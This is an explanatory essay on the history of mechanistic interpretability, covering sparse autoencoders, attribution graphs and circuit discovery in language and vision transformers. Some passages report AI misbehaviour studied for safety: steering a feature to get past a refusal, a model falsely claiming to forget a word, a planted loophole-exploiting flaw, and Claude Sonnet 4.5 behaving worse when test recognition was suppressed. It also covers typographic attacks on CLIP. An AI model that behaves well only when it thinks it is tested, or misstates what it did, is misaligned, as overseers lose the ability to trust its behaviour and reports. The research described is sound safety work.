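It was unclear whether SAEs would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model that Anthropic had released eleven weeks earlier. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

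| Features in the SAE | Share that never fired on 10 million tokens | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Roughly two-thirds of the more than 30 million features that Anthropic is often said to have found in Claude 3 Sonnet were inactive in this test of 10 million tokens. Some may represent things too rare to appear in that sample. Templeton and colleagues regarded the inactive features as a fault of the training procedure that later work could reduce.

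The active features could be very general. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by holding a feature at an artificially high value. When they held a feature for scam emails at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally have refused to do.

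In another experiment, a user asked the model to forget a word. The model said it had, but a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its input. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When the researchers raised the feature's activation to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it.

These experiments show that the features affect the output, but not that the model ordinarily uses them this way, because the researchers pushed the features far outside their normal range. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check how well it captured the model's computation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

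This is the first feature dictionary for a production model, published six years and eleven months after the transformer was introduced. It covers one layer and shows what the model represents there, but not how the model computes those representations.

### Back to InceptionV1

In June 2024 Liv Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied SAEs to that CNN's early layers. The families of curve detectors described earlier in the Circuits thread had no dedicated neuron for some orientations. The SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled these gaps, and they split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

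The account of even the best-understood part of the best-understood CNN had therefore been incomplete, and researchers found the missing features with a method they had developed on transformers. This was more than eleven years after AlexNet, so a feature dictionary took a long time to produce for CNNs too.

### Tracing a single answer

A feature dictionary is like a list of a program's variables without the code that connects them. The non-linear MLP layers were still the main obstacle to tracing these connections, and *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had proposed a way around them. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a layer's activations. It can therefore replace the MLP layer, using readable features instead of neurons.

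Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a whole model in March 2025. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer $\ell$. Each feature reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ there and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^\ell\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

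Here $a^\ell$ contains the features' activations and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP layer. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero. Because one feature can write to many layers, the resulting circuits are much simpler.

Replacing all the MLP layers in this way gives a replacement model. The largest one built for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The researchers excluded easy cases, where the original was more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, 50% agreement is too low to treat the two models as equivalent.

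To explain one answer, they therefore build a local replacement model for that prompt alone. They add the transcoder's errors back in, so that the output matches exactly, and fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original model. With the attention fixed, the features affect each other linearly, up to the threshold at which each one activates. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is its total weight on a later feature $t$, its contribution is

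$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The contributions to $t$ add up exactly to its input. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a later feature contributes 2 to that feature's input. If the total input is 5, this is 40% of it. The attribution graph is the network of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, all leading to features that promote the token "DAG". Features for "Digital" excite features that promote a D in the first remaining position, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for an A and a G. Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym that begins with N.

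The word "National" has almost no effect in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences which words the attention heads attend to, an influence the method can't show because it fixes the attention weights. The graph therefore shows what information moves between words but not why the model moves it. Elhage and colleagues had separated these two questions in 2021, and the new method addressed only the first. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added an account of the attention weights in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

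A full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. Software removes the less important connections, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections often remain, and a person then has to group the features and decide what they mean. The researchers also checked the graphs by changing features in the original model, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs.

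A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, another commercial model. It reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is good for a task nobody could do a few years earlier, but the method still fails on most prompts, and a safety team can't study only the ones on which it works.

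Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that let others apply the method to models with downloadable weights. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website where people can explore the graphs.

### The dates

| Milestone | Toy or small model | Full-sized or production model | Time since the transformer (June 2017) | Time since BERT (October 2018) |
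|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traced circuit | December 2021 | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | 4 years 1 month |
| Feature dictionary | October 2023 | May 2024 | 6 years 11 months | 5 years 7 months |
| Automated tracing of single answers | 2024 | March 2025 | 7 years 9 months | 6 years 5 months |

The date for automated tracing in small models is debatable. It is based on the 2024 work on transcoders, from which Ameisen and colleagues took the core of their method for building graphs.

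In each case researchers moved from a small model to a larger one within about a year. Most of the lag came before the small-scale result, when researchers were still looking for a method or hardly anyone was working on the problem. The lag for a particular model can be far shorter than the lag for its architecture. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it was eleven weeks. Once researchers have a method, they can apply it to a new model of the same kind without new ideas, though they need to do new training runs and labeling.

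### Whether the tools are mature

Much of the dispute is about SAEs, because so many later tools depend on them or on related methods. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would deprioritize SAE research after probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that such results depend heavily on the comparison. Some researchers had reported that SAE features classified text better than a model's raw activations, but a 2025 study found that this advantage shrank against a stronger ordinary probe. In a benchmark that requires a model to answer in a chosen language, changing the raw activations scored 84.5 and using SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different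 layers, so this doesn't prove that the SAE caused the lower score.

These tests all have a known target. If a developer wants to detect harmful requests and has labelled examples, it makes sense to train a probe. An SAE might be more useful for finding something nobody has thought to look for, such as the feature for base64 strings that encode text. Templeton and colleagues made a similar argument. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it happens once and gives researchers millions of features to search, whereas a probe may need a new dataset for every concept. The negative results do little to rule out this use of SAEs, but they also don't show that SAEs are good at it.

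A more basic question is whether the features are real parts of the model's computation. Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a copy of their transformer with shuffled weights. Apart from single-token features, they couldn't interpret most of what it found, which suggested that the clearer features from the original model reflected what that model had learned. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later experiments in which common automatic interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models in several settings. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that features reflect learned computation, even if people who inspect them can tell trained models from random ones.

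Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found another problem with averages. A few features supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median SAE, the ten that fire most often supply 7.8% of the total, and in some SAEs they supply more than 30%. The features that contribute most were also less interpretable and more often near-duplicates of others. An SAE can therefore have a good average score even if the features that matter most for an explanation are hard to interpret.

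Activation patching can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which researchers patched a direction with two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no connection to the output, while the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Patching passed information from the first part to the second, which changed the answer through a route the model didn't usually use. A successful intervention therefore shows that a change can produce an effect, but it doesn't necessarily show how the unmodified model works.

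Researchers may not have needed dictionaries for tracing at all, since Arora and colleagues found that small circuits of ordinary neurons can match those built from SAE features. They repeated one of Anthropic's best-known examples, in which a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic's graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

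They then varied a single neuron across 50 such questions. In most cases this made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Using neurons avoids the need to train a dictionary and the errors that a dictionary introduces. But Arora and colleagues wrote that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they chose the 23 by hand.

This counts against the claim that SAEs were indispensable, but it supports the idea behind attribution graphs. A different team found a similar chain of steps in a different model using different units, which would be surprising if the graphs were mostly an artefact of the transcoder.

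Some developers already use interpretability in audits. Amodei describes an exercise in which one Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The test was favourable because the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

Anthropic later used such tools on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. According to the model's September 2025 system card, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases when researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test. This is evidence that a model's good behaviour in tests may partly depend on its recognising them, which would have been difficult to show with behavioural tests alone. But the researchers already suspected this problem and knew roughly what to look for, and they did not show that the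 model had no other problems.

Amodei set a much higher standard in April 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, among many other faults. He was more cautious about the field as a whole, but bet strongly that it would meet that standard within five to ten years.

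The published evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has reached this goal. To claim that a tool reliably detects most problems, researchers would need to know how many it misses, including in models where nobody planted a flaw. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still thought it was unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They list incompleteness and scalability among the open problems. If "by 2027" means the end of that year, Anthropic has about a year left. Its current tools help skilled investigators with some questions, but meeting the goal would require a tool that people can trust when it finds no problems.

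## 2020–2026: the separate catch-up for vision transformers

Vision transformers (ViTs) allow the closest comparison with CNNs, and the clock for them starts in October 2020.

A ViT processes the image patches and a class token, an extra position whose final vector the classifier uses to choose a label. Many of the studies examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions and often uses a ViT to process the images. CLIP differs from InceptionV1 in both training and architecture, so results on ordinary ViT classifiers can be compared more fairly with those on InceptionV1.

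### Comparing layers and picturing neurons

The fifth neuron in one network has no counterpart in another, so researchers can't compare two architectures neuron by neuron. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two layers' activations on the same images, with each column's mean subtracted, the linear version is

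$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

A CKA score of 1 means the layers are the same up to rotation and scale. Raghu and colleagues found that a ViT's layers resemble each other much more than those of a ResNet, a common type of CNN. CKA, like a probe, takes only a list of vectors as input, so it worked on ViTs without changes. In the same year, Chefer and colleagues produced relevance maps for ViTs, which resemble the saliency maps of 2013. Read-out methods therefore reached ViTs within little more than a year.

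Pictures of individual neurons took two years. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, published a technique in October 2022. In December, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, adapted the feature visualisation that researchers had developed for CNNs. A ViT represents each patch $p$ at layer $l$ by a list of numbers, so they chose one entry $i$ and looked for the image that maximises it across all patches:

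$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\sum_k\sum_p A_{l,p,i}\big(a_k(x)\big)-\lambda\,TV(x)$$

Each $a_k$ randomly shifts the image, changes its colours and adds noise, and $TV$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. These remedies closely resemble those Olah and colleagues described in 2017.

The method worked on the MLP neurons but failed on the query, key and value vectors, where it produced the fine, meaningless patterns seen in early work on CNNs. Ghiasi and colleagues attributed the difference to size. The MLP layer of their main model has 3,072 neurons, while the other vectors have only 768 entries, which probably have to hold many features each. This explanation fits the theory of superposition, though they didn't test it directly. The method worked on 38 models, and each picture took at most 90 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

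Researchers had success interpreting MLP neurons in vision transformers, although Anthropic's researchers had made little progress with those in language models. In the vision transformers, neurons in early layers responded to edges and textures and those in later layers to whole objects, much as in a CNN. This suggests that some of the difficulty of interpreting MLP layers in language models came from language rather than from the transformer architecture.

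Ghiasi and colleagues also prevented the class token from exchanging information with the patches until the last of the 12 layers, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.2% to 78.6%. When they applied the classifier to a single patch instead of the class token, it was still right 75.8% of the time on average. The ViT seems to keep information at its place in the image until the last layer, then spread it to every position, much like the average pooling at the end of many CNNs. Raghu and colleagues had instead suggested that ViTs keep information localised all the way through.

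Ghiasi and colleagues compared how the architectures use backgrounds by hiding either the labelled object or everything around it. The table gives normalised top-5 accuracy, where an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the model's five best guesses.

| Model | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 95.6 | 31.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.6 | 96.2 | 33.7 |
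| ResNet-50 | 98.0 | 89.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9 | 90.7 | 19.7 |

The ViTs used the background better than the convolutional networks when it was all they had, but their performance fell less when it was removed. The boxes around objects are rectangular, so the "object only" images still contained some background. Training may also explain part of the gap, since strong ViTs of this kind usually had extra pretraining.

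### Describing heads in words

The logit lens turns a language model's internal vectors into words. Three years and two months after it came out, *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) projected a ViT classifier's internal vectors onto its classes. This method describes what a layer writes better than what it detects, because a ViT takes in patches of pixels but outputs classes. In a language model, the input and output are both tokens, so researchers can describe the patterns a layer detects in the same vocabulary as its predictions.

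CLIP provides a richer vocabulary, because it places images and captions in a shared space. The output of an attention layer is a sum over heads and positions, as Elhage and colleagues had stressed in 2021, so researchers can separate what each patch contributes to the class token through each head. *TraceCLIP* (2026) writes the contribution of patch $i$ through head $h$ in layer $l$ as

$$C_i^{l,h}=W_{\text{proj}}\Big(A_{0i}^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}\,\text{LN}(x_i^l)\Big).$$

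$A_{0i}$ is the attention from the class token to the patch, $W_{OV}$ is the head's output-value circuit, and LN is a rescaling step. $W_{\text{proj}}$ maps the result into the shared space, where researchers can compare it with the vector for a phrase such as "a striped animal".

In 2023, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used the fact that attention heads' contributions add up in the model's output to describe CLIP's heads in words. They found heads that specialise in properties such as shape or location. The output-value circuit was published in December 2021, so extending it to images took about two years. The descriptions cover what a head adds directly to the output and leave out its influence on later layers. They also depend on CLIP's training with captions, so they don't carry over to a ViT trained only on labels.

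### Feature dictionaries and Prisma

Researchers trained the first sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on vision transformers in 2024, within about a year of the first results on language models. Hugo Fry described one of them in a post on the forum LessWrong. Gorton applied SAEs to InceptionV1, a CNN, the same year, so researchers began using the method on CNNs no earlier than on ViTs, even though CNNs had a head start of almost eight years.

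Joseph, Suresh and colleagues released *Prisma*, a free toolkit, in April 2025. It gives researchers access to the internal activations of more than 75 image and video transformers through one interface. It also includes more than 80 trained SAEs for CLIP and DINO (a ViT trained without labels), as well as toy ViTs with one to four layers. The interface deliberately copies TransformerLens, a 2022 library for language models.

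The SAEs activated many more features on images than on text. In GPT-2, 12 to 74 features are typically active per token. In CLIP, more than 500 were active per patch for a similar quality of reconstruction, and around 2,000 in some layers. When Joseph and colleagues limited the SAE to 64 or 128 active features, many of these features still had several meanings.

They offered several possible reasons but left the question open. Images may contain more information per position than text does. This version of CLIP divides an image into about 50 positions, while GPT-2 handles 1,024 tokens, about 20 times as many. Dividing the 500 features per patch by 20 gives 25, which is within the range for language. Training methods designed for text may also suit images badly. An explanation that involves 500 features at every patch is hard to read, so a dictionary that technically meets the milestone can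 be much less useful for images.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (September 2025) reports more encouraging results. It covers SAEs on a ViT classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, with 6,600 features labelled by hand across all layers. In blind ratings, both experts and 16 non-experts found the features easier to interpret than raw neurons in every layer. The SAEs read the residual stream, so these neurons were probably single dimensions of it, and there is no reason to expect those to be meaningful. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier success with MLP neurons.

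The second layer of the ViT has curve detectors that together cover all orientations, as in InceptionV1. Another feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner falls inside one patch. A filter that slides across the image one pixel at a time wouldn't have this limitation. The ViT also has features for particular rows, columns and patches, which it needs because nothing else encodes a patch's position.

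### Connecting features across layers

By April 2024, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis had already drawn graphs of connected concepts for both CNNs and transformers in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*. They grouped similar image segments at each layer into concepts such as "wheel" or "asphalt". To connect an earlier concept to a later one, they calculated for each segment whether moving the earlier layer's activations towards the first concept would bring the later layer's closer to the second. The weight of the connection is the share of segments for which this holds, so 40 out of 50 gives 0.8.

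For the class "tow truck", more than half of the concepts in the late layers of a ResNet-50 concerned the background, compared with one in a transformer. This agrees with the finding that ViTs depend less on backgrounds. The comparison was possible because the method treats every architecture alike, but the method does not show how attention moves information. Computing a graph of four layers took about 15 minutes, and computing one of all layers took 36 hours.

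The residual replacement model goes further. It replaces the residual stream at each layer with SAE features and estimates how strongly each feature $u$ affects the output $m$ through a feature $d$ in the next layer:

$$I(u\to d)=\nabla_d m\;\nabla_u d\;(u-u')$$

Here $u'$ is the feature's median activation across the dataset. The software selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that most affect them, and so on back to the first layer.

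Studies of language circuits typically use short prompts, but this ViT divides an image into hundreds of patches. Averaging each feature over all patches made the calculation about 200 times faster, reducing it to a few seconds per image. ViTs also have noisier gradients than language models, which makes estimates like this one unreliable. Correcting the gradients raised the circuits' faithfulness on the ViT classifier from 74.2% to 94.1%, compared with 30.2% for randomly chosen features.

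In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green appear in the first layers, features for round shapes from layer 6, and a feature specific to this apple in layer 9. A circuit for one curve detector combines lines into curves, as in InceptionV1. The same method showed that the model relies partly on graffiti to recognize the class "freight car". Removing such misleading features raised the model's score from 0.854 to 0.904 at telling the real object apart from its usual surroundings, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.1 points.

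This is both a traced circuit and an automated trace of a single answer, and it came only six months after Ameisen and colleagues published attribution graphs for language models. But it bypasses the attention heads and MLP layers, so it shows which features lead to which others, not how the model computes the step.

### Vi-CD

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), which applies the procedure of ACDC to the components of a ViT. ACDC is a 2023 algorithm that removes a language model's connections one at a time.

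The nodes of the graph are attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges are the connections between them through the residual stream. To keep the graph small, all the heads in a layer share a single input node. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads therefore has 2,041 edges, compared with about 32,000 in Conmy and colleagues' graph of GPT-2, which has the same number of layers and heads. Because the heads share an input node, the circuit can't show which head in a layer receives the information, or whether the information changes where the head attends or what it copies.

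The corrupted inputs that ACDC needs are harder to make from images. In a sentence, a researcher can simply change a name, but a zebra covers many patches, and no single replacement patch means "no zebra". Żukowska and colleagues used a dataset in which software had cut the object out of each photograph and filled the hole with plausible background. If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ contributes on the original image and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ what it contributes on the altered one, component $v$ receives

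$$\text{in}_v=\sum_{u}\Big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\Big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 2 on the zebra photograph, and 1 and 2 on the version without the zebra. Removing the first edge changes the total from 5 to 3, while removing the second changes nothing, so the second can't be carrying information about the zebra.

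Vi-CD prunes edges as ACDC does, but measures the effect of each removal on the score of the correct class instead of the whole distribution of predictions, because a classifier has no vocabulary of tokens. The researchers used 128 correctly classified images per class and set the threshold so that the circuit kept more than 80% of the model's performance.

They tested it on ViT-B, trained on ImageNet, and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. On ViT-B, circuits with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total, classified the target class almost perfectly. These circuits were about a tenth the size of equally accurate ones from EAP-IG, the best rival method.

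The "ten times sparser" figure compares Vi-CD with an adapted version of EAP-IG, not with published ViT circuits. EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, was developed for language models, and Żukowska and colleagues themselves adapted it to ViTs using Prisma. Vi-CD also tests every edge directly, which takes more computation. A simpler gradient method, EAP, did hardly better than removing edges at random. The noisy gradients described above may be the reason, since the comparison did not correct for them.

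Later evidence also suggests caution about gradient methods on images. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) applies edge attribution to a model that locates objects in partly hidden scenes. Removing the 100 top-ranked edges had an effect similar to removing 100 random edges, and removing the next 100 did less damage than removing random ones.

The circuits broadly make sense. Those for two corgi breeds overlap more with each other than with the revolver circuit, which overlaps most with the circuits for other weapons. But the circuit for a class changes when the researchers use different images of that class. Two circuits for the same class typically share 60–80% of the edges that appear in either. About a third of edges appeared in at least nine out of ten runs, and connections from attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this variation as redundancy in the model,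 but larger samples gave more consistent circuits, so part of it is noise from the method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this problem for circuits made of neurons by guaranteeing that small changes to the dataset won't change whether a neuron belongs to the circuit.

### Typographic attacks

Vi-CD's most practical test concerned typographic attacks. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) gives the example of a model classifying a cat labeled "Goose" as a goose. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuit that carries the written word and suppressed the word's direction in the activations along that circuit.

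| Type of text | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

They set the intervention's strength to reduce successful attacks by about 90%, so the last two columns are the informative ones. The side effects were small except for text along the border. Suppressing random edges worked much less well, which is good evidence that the circuit carries the attack. In a second test, on misleading captions that mention weapons, suppressing the circuits reduced errors from 11.7% to around 5%, but suppressing random edges also reduced them to around 9%, so part of the benefit did not depend on the particular circuit.

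*Dyslexify* (2025) had defended CLIP in a similar way eight months earlier, using a set of attention heads without the connections between them. Its probes detected the written word only in the second half of the layers, but Vi-CD could block attacks by intervening in early layers. The early layers may process the letters in a form that the probes couldn't detect, before later heads turn them into a class.

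### Was Vi-CD the first?

Żukowska and colleagues' claim that Vi-CD is the first edge-based circuit discovery in vision transformers is true only in a narrow sense. Kowal and colleagues had published weighted connections between concepts in ViTs two years earlier. The residual replacement model, which Żukowska and colleagues don't cite, appeared seven months earlier with edges between features and tests of whether those edges were causal. Joseph and colleagues had connected Prisma to ACDC a year earlier, though they published no circuits found this way.

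A fourth candidate is a method for finding visual circuits automatically, which Rajaram and colleagues first presented at a 2023 workshop. Joseph and colleagues cite it as work on vision transformers, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* lists it under CNNs. Żukowska and colleagues say it finds circuits of components without modelling the connections between them.

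Vi-CD appears to be the first to test the individual connections between a ViT's own heads and MLP layers by patching them. It shows which components communicate but not what information they pass, so in that respect it achieves less than the earlier feature circuits. Nobody has yet explained a ViT's heads role by role, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2 in 2022.

### The dates compared

| Milestone | First reached on ViTs | Time since ViT (October 2020) | Language transformers, since June 2017 | CNNs, since AlexNet |
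|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-outs | 2021 | About 1 year or less | At most 2 years | 11 months |
| Causal tests | December 2022 | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 11 months to 2 years 10 months | Unclear |
| Traced circuit | September 2025 | 4 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 7 years 3 months |
| Feature dictionary | 2024 | 3 to 4 years | 6 years 11 months | More than 11 years |
| Automated tracing of single answers | September 2025 | 4 years 11 months | 7 years 9 months | Not reached |

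CLIP is far smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, but it is widely used, so its feature dictionary counts as one for a production model. If the concept graphs of April 2024 count as circuits, the third interval falls to three and a half years.

Counting from each architecture's starting date, interpretability research reached every comparable stage faster for ViTs than for CNNs, or about as fast. It also reached the later stages faster for ViTs than for language transformers. Much of this speed came from reusing earlier methods, since by 2024 researchers could take SAEs and patching from work on language. The time each tool took to move from language to vision is a more revealing measure. SAEs took about a year, and attribution graphs inspired a version for images within six months. ACDC took three years, from April 2023 to April 2026, to produce published circuits of a ViT's own components.

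### Why ACDC took three years

One explanation for the delay is that images have no discrete tokens to swap. The dates give this some support, because SAEs need no corrupted input and were quickly applied to vision transformers. Good corrupted images are also hard to make. In *Readout is not Recovery*, only 27 of 100 partly hidden examples were suitable for scoring edges.

But researchers could have worked around this obstacle, because activation patching doesn't require a matching input. Conmy and colleagues list projects that replaced activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset. Critics had objected that such values take a model outside its normal range, so the results would have been weaker, but researchers accepted this compromise in work on language. The residual replacement model used medians and didn't need altered photographs. Researchers could also have looked for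 the typographic attack circuit in 2023 without inpainting, because adding a word to a photograph produces a matched pair about as easily as changing a name in a sentence.

The field lacked ready-made software and, probably, people who wanted to use it. Researchers already had enough computing power, since Vi-CD's graph is far smaller than the one ACDC had searched in GPT-2. Joseph and colleagues wrote in 2025 that vision had fallen behind partly because of limited access to tools and trained weights, and that no other open toolkit existed specifically for this work. They were promoting their own toolkit, Prisma, but the dates support their account, since Vi-CD's researchers built their baselines on Prisma and published a year after its release. Barez and colleagues add that researchers often treated work on vision and on language as separate fields, which would have slowed the exchange of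 methods even without any technical barrier.

The missing tokens probably account for some of the design work in Vi-CD and for the poor performance of methods transferred unchanged, but they don't explain the three-year delay. The small number of people working on ViTs better explains most of it, although the evidence is indirect: once researchers tried, they solved the technical problems with methods that were mostly already available.

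## 2017–2026: researchers, access to models and computing power

Circuit discovery took three years to reach vision transformers, mainly because few people were working on it. The longer delays for language transformers might have the same cause, though researchers could also have lacked access to suitable models or the computing power to study them.

These explanations imply different patterns in the results. If too few people were working on a problem, results should have come soon after someone took it up. If access was the obstacle, results should have come soon after companies published their models' weights, and employees of companies with private models should have had a head start. If computing power was the obstacle, the first results should have come from large models that needed a lot of it, because smaller models would not have been enough.

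### Who was working on interpretability in 2020

Three years after the transformer appeared, machine learning researchers still paid more attention to images than to language. ICML is one of the main machine learning conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, as cited any conference run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

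This count covers machine learning in general, but interpretability followed the same pattern. Outside language research, saliency maps were the dominant method. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. The people who knew how to trace circuits were working on CNNs.

Language researchers had their own sizeable interpretability community. Its main workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at the two largest language conferences in 2020, and 160 in 2023. That is growth of about 21% a year, the fastest of any track that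 had existed since 2020. Their definition includes papers on the limitations and robustness of models, so only some of the 90 papers examined a network's internals.

A general shortage of interpretability researchers is a poor explanation for the delay. Dozens of teams were publishing on language models in 2020, but none of them traced a circuit in a transformer, and few were trying to. Elhage and colleagues wrote that their work differed from earlier studies of attention heads mainly in its goal. They wanted to explain the whole computation from input to output, whereas the earlier studies had described attention patterns.

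Companies also had little commercial reason to pay for such work. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people in language research in 2024, and 31% thought interpretability was unimportant for engineering large language models, the highest share for any of the five areas in the survey. Olah, who had led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, said in 2021 that there were no very compelling examples yet of researchers using interpretability to improve a model. Some colleagues were openly hostile, including one Olah respected, who had said years earlier that all interpretability research was worthless.

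### What happened when four people switched to language

Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. Amodei, another founder, recalls that they made interpretability central to the company and decided to focus it on language models. In December 2021, four and a half years after the transformer was introduced, they published the first mathematical framework for its circuits. Hardly anyone seems to have attempted this kind of analysis for about the first three and a half of those years, and the work itself took about one year.

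The work also went well from the start. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in 2021, Olah said he had switched to language models "very recently" and was an amateur in that field. The work was very preliminary, but the team had already reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits related to "meta-learning", probably the induction heads it published that December. Olah said that this "actually seems quite easy". The remark is useful evidence because he made it before anyone knew how the research would turn out.

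The team was small. Anthropic had 17 employees at the time of the interview, and the paper credits the framework mainly to conversations and experiments among four of them:

- **Chris Olah** developed the basic ideas and discovered induction heads.
- **Nelson Elhage** found neurons that seem to delete information from the residual stream, which supported the view of the stream as a channel between layers.
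- **Catherine Olsson** examined dozens of neurons and attention heads in detail.
- **Neel Nanda** worked on how attention heads combine.

This is what one would expect if the main obstacle had been that nobody was working on the problem. But Olah had spent years on CNN circuits, and the team of four had the company's software and large models, so four other researchers might have needed much longer.

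A lack of researchers explains the wait for the first circuit much better than the wait for the first feature dictionary. The same team's work on MLP layers stalled, and Amodei writes that superposition "blocked progress for a while". Capable people worked on the problem throughout, but almost two years passed between the framework and Anthropic's first detailed results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in October 2023.

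### Two communities with little contact

Many of the people who joined after 2021 came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they often came because they believed language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared the results would help others build dangerous models. Many researchers in the older community didn't know the newer one existed.

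As a result, the newcomers repeated some existing work. A popular 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in language models, although Vig and colleagues had applied it to GPT-2 in 2020. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained publicly that a new paper on controlling models through their representations ignored about five years of research, including better baselines.

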